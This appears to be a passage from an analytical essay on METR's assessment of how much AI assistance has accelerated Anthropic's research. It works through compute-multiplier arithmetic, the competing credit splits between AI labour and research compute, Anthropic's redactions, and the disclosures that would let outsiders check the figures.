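If compute grows 4.1× a year, c is 1.41, and if algorithmic progress is 10× a year, s is 2.30. The factor is then 2 + 0.61, or about 2.6, which is near the bottom of Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, the factor would be 3.3, slightly above her range. Her range corresponds to algorithmic progress of about 4× to 17× a year before the speed-up.

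If the speed-up is a instead of 2, the factor is a + (a − 1) × c/s. The table applies this formula to the different estimates. The second column gives the extra progress in one year, in months at Anthropic's old pace.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Extra months in a year | Faster growth in multipliers, if algorithms had improved 10× a year | The same, if they had improved 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, METR's lowest | 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
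| 1.4, all developers included | 4.8 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.63, dprkay's fit with a jump | 7.6 | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.9, METR's main estimate | 10.8 | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 2.9, METR's highest | 22.8 | 4.1 times | 5.3 times |

These factors multiply the logarithms of the yearly rates, so the rates themselves change by much more. If total progress doubled, an old rate of 10× a year would become 10² × 4.1, or 410×, rather than 26×. Reaching that rate would take almost nine methods a year, each worth 2×, so Anthropic would need a new one about every six weeks. An old rate of 3× would become 37×, which would take about five such methods.

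A lab that regularly finds new multipliers, as Amodei says Anthropic does, could conceivably compound 2× gains five or nine times. But the 410× figure is a reason to doubt that every point still represents the same proportional increase in effective compute, and the same doubt applies to the public index. If Anthropic's newer models also gain points from thinking longer when they answer, or from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index, multipliers grew more slowly than the table suggests.

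### How much came from AI and how much from chips

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs of it doing so.

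Cotra estimates how much more productive AI would have to make researchers for methods to improve 2 to 3 times faster. Developing new methods takes labour to devise and program them, and compute to test them. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, to 4 to 9 times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own productivity gain at about 12 times.

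That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the link between labour and progress is disputed. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview in the spring, the 130 people who chose to respond reported an average gain of about 4 times. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If compute grows 4.1× and algorithms improve 10× a year, this implies that algorithmic progress rises with labour to the power of about 0.26, compared with Cotra's 0.5. The staff's 12-fold gain would then make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, or about 2.5 times as fast with Cotra's exponent.

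A more direct challenge to the 80% comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, posted on November 28. He uses a model from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute means the compute used for experiments, not for training the final model. Karthik Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become K times more productive has a strong incentive to give them K times more compute, since otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Measured in logarithms, AI supplies 55% of that gain and the added compute supplies 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, which leaves 20% for everything else.

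The productivity gain needed is also smaller if research compute rises with labour. Under Tadepalli's equation, making progress in methods 2.6 times faster would then take a 2.6-fold gain in labour, rather than the 5.7-fold gain needed if research compute keeps to its old trend. In that case, the staff's estimate of a 12-fold gain would be far more than the acceleration requires, at least before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

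METR's published findings don't settle whether research compute grew this way, because its statement about training compute doesn't directly cover experiments. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 work on post-training gains, reads the same assessment the opposite way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that only labour growth has accelerated, and he takes the speed-up as evidence against economists who expected a compute shortage to hold research back. If Tadepalli is right, that inference is weaker, because the researchers had more compute to go with their faster work. Some staff comments fit his view. One researcher told METR that writing code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

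The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that extra compute always costs the same. A lab that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, Tadepalli acknowledges this but calculates that the price of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. He thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic was simply slow to reallocate its compute, because labs think about allocation constantly.

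Much of the disagreement is probably about credit, and the rules for dividing credit between two labs also apply here. If the extra experiments were worth paying for only because AI had made researchers faster, AI could get the full 80% under the removal rule, because removing AI would also remove the reason for the extra compute. A Shapley division under Tadepalli's equation gives AI 44%. Neither division changes the multiplier of the methods that Anthropic found. How credit is divided matters to someone who wants to know whether a cap on research compute would slow the company down, or whether a rival with equally good models but fewer chips could keep pace.

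### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that wasn't already public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

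The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress are the figures inferred in the table above. If the public version included them, at 40× or 400× a year for example, readers could check whether the rise in AECI reflects more efficient training or something else. Without them, outsiders must derive the multiplier from benchmark scores and an assumed growth rate, much as they did before anyone had access. The redactions also hide rival explanations. In one interview, a researcher gave a preferred interpretation of the data, but the public version reveals only that it was a factor other than AI.

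The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR's "about twice" is probably best treated as an informed judgement by people who saw much more than the published graph, rather than a measurement that the graph alone supports.

A dispute over an earlier document shows what the public version of a report can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. The public wording was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97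 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is weak evidence about its methods. Information can accelerate other developers only if they don't already have it, so Anthropic presumably believes that at least some of its methods are ahead of theirs. But it also has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, whether or not rivals would gain much from them.

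### A faster lab and a faster frontier

Even the unredacted data would mainly compare Anthropic with its own past. Suppose a lab is five months behind a leader moving at the same pace, and then doubles its speed. It catches up in five months. In that time it has made ten months of progress at its old pace, but it hasn't yet moved the frontier.

Something like this may have happened if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted reasoning training later than OpenAI. Anthropic, which had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, caught up and took the lead, and the frontier's rate of improvement didn't double twice. On this reading, a good part of the 1.9 comes from Anthropic adopting a known method late, and much of the credit belongs to whoever developed it first. This would also explain why METR's figure falls when it includes other developers. It is harder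 to reconcile with METR's guess that AI assistance now causes most of the acceleration, although METR allows for other causes in late 2025, when the change began.

Anthropic's future effect on the frontier depends on whether its rivals have sped up too. If it started level with a competitor that kept to the old pace, progress at 1.9 times that pace would put it 10.8 months ahead after a year. If the competitor had accelerated equally, Anthropic would have no lead. METR's estimate is compatible with either case. OpenAI's researchers are certainly using much more AI. dprkay reads a graph from OpenAI as showing that its heavier users doubled their daily spending on model output between July 10 and August 15. Any lead would last only until others found or copied the methods behind it, and Anthropic's internal data can't be used to determine how long that would take.

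### What Anthropic could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be the combined compute multiplier of Anthropic's current training methods over those of October 2025, measured at two amounts of compute and confirmed by an evaluator. If Anthropic published it, competitors would learn how much improvement is possible but not which methods produced it. That may help them, but far less than knowing how to achieve the improvement.

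To explain the jump at Mythos Preview, Anthropic would also have to publish the training compute of its main models, though relative figures would be enough. For example, if Anthropic said that Mythos Preview took four times as much compute as Opus 4.6, readers could separate most of the effect of size from the effect of methods.

Answering Tadepalli's objection requires a record of research compute over time, and Anthropic has made a start. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the lab allocates its compute. It also gives a snapshot of all three for Anthropic. A snapshot can't show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025; that would require the same figures going back at least two years. Anthropic has also been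 inconsistent about outside checks. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned review of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Estimating Anthropic's share of the field's progress would also require equivalent figures from other labs. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind agreed to similar terms, one evaluator could test that company's unreleased models and Anthropic's on the same private benchmarks, date them by the same rule, and publish how far apart the two labs were each month.
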